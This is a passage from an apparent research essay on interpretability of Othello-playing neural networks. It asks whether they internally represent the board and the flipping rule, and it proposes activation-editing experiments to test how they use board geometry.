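The networks tended to group together boards that have the same legal moves. When the researchers retrained one to output the whole board, its mistakes often left the set of legal moves unchanged. We would expect this if training on next moves had mainly preserved the information needed to predict the next move. But the experiment tests how a network learns a new task rather than how it plays Othello. Random labels are also hard to learn even from a perfect record of the board, because two boards that differ in one square have similar activations and may have opposite labels. So the result does not overturn the 0.98 for compression, but it counts against the idea that the board is the network's general-purpose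 summary of a game.

### Whether local rules can preserve the flipping rule

Many local rules can together preserve the flipping rule exactly, because the flipping rule is itself a set of 960 local rules, one for each pattern that makes a move legal. Each rule flips the trapped discs when a player fills the pattern's empty square. These rules never conflict, because lines that leave a square in different directions share no other square. A circuit that applied all 960 would produce the right board after every move. It would also be quite unlike a memorised table, since each rule applies to a vast number of boards.

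Whether the network mirrors the flipping relation depends on whether its rules are complete and their errors cancel, not on whether they are called heuristics. The rule for A4 is not one of the 960 conditions, because it ignores colours and can push D4 the wrong way. Rules like it could still combine to give the right board, much as Llama's addition neurons look like separate heuristics but jointly produce a position on a circle. In the random-games version, the errors seem to cancel almost completely, since the results from its probes, edits and compression score are consistent. There is no good reason to say that the championship version preserves the relation.

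This mirroring holds between whole lists of moves and whole boards, which is weaker than step-by-step mirroring. The rule for A4 maps a move and some occupied squares to a likely change of owner. That is an operation on items, but it isn't flipping. If the network's representation of the board is a sum of such votes, it should have more errors where the votes are wrong. For instance, researchers could collect games in which the move A4 leaves D4 with the opponent, and check whether the probe for D4 fails more often in those games than in others.

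An experimenter could also test whether the network uses one board to produce the next. After "F5, D6, C3, D3, C4", White can play B3, which traps C3 against the white disc on D3 and C4 against the white disc on D5. Suppose the experimenter changes D5 to black in the activations for every move from D6 onwards, then adds B3 to the list of moves. B3 is still legal because it traps C3, but it no longer traps C4. If the network applies the flipping rule to its earlier board, the probe for C4 should now read "mine" for Black instead of "yours". If it works from the list alone, the reading should stay "yours". The edit changes only D5, so a different reading for C4 could not come from D5's own direction.

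### Displacing one square

Showing that the network uses its geometry requires a different edit, which changes a square's location relative to the others but keeps its state. The position after "D3, C3" is suitable for this test. Black can play B3, C4, E6 or F5. E6 and F5 are legal because the white disc on E5 lies between E6 and E4 on column E, and between F5 and D5 on row 5.

An experimenter could use Lee's product form to calculate the average step from one column's vectors to the next, using the other seven rows, then move E5's vector half a step towards column F. If later layers find lines from the positions of the vectors, E5 is still on row 5, between D5 and F5, but no longer on column E. E6 should therefore lose more probability than F5. Moving E5 half a step along its column should have the opposite effect. B3 and C4 don't depend on E5, so their probabilities should hardly change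 in either case.

In a network that checks a fixed list of patterns, shifting E5's vector would instead weaken the reading of E5 in every pattern that includes it, so F5 and E6 would both lose probability. If neighbouring directions overlap, the shift towards column F would also add a trace of a disc on F5. Since a legal move needs an empty square, F5 would then probably lose more than E6. The two accounts therefore predict opposite results. The experimenter would have to repeat the edit for many squares and positions, and compare it with random displacements that weaken the reading of E5 by the same amount.

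If the failures followed the lines of the board, they would show that the relations among the vectors have a causal effect and that success depends on those relations matching the board. If the failures did not follow those lines, the layout could still matter earlier, while the network is building the board. To look for this, the experimenter could take the example with B3, displace D5 first along the diagonal through C4 and then across it, and check when C4 stops flipping.
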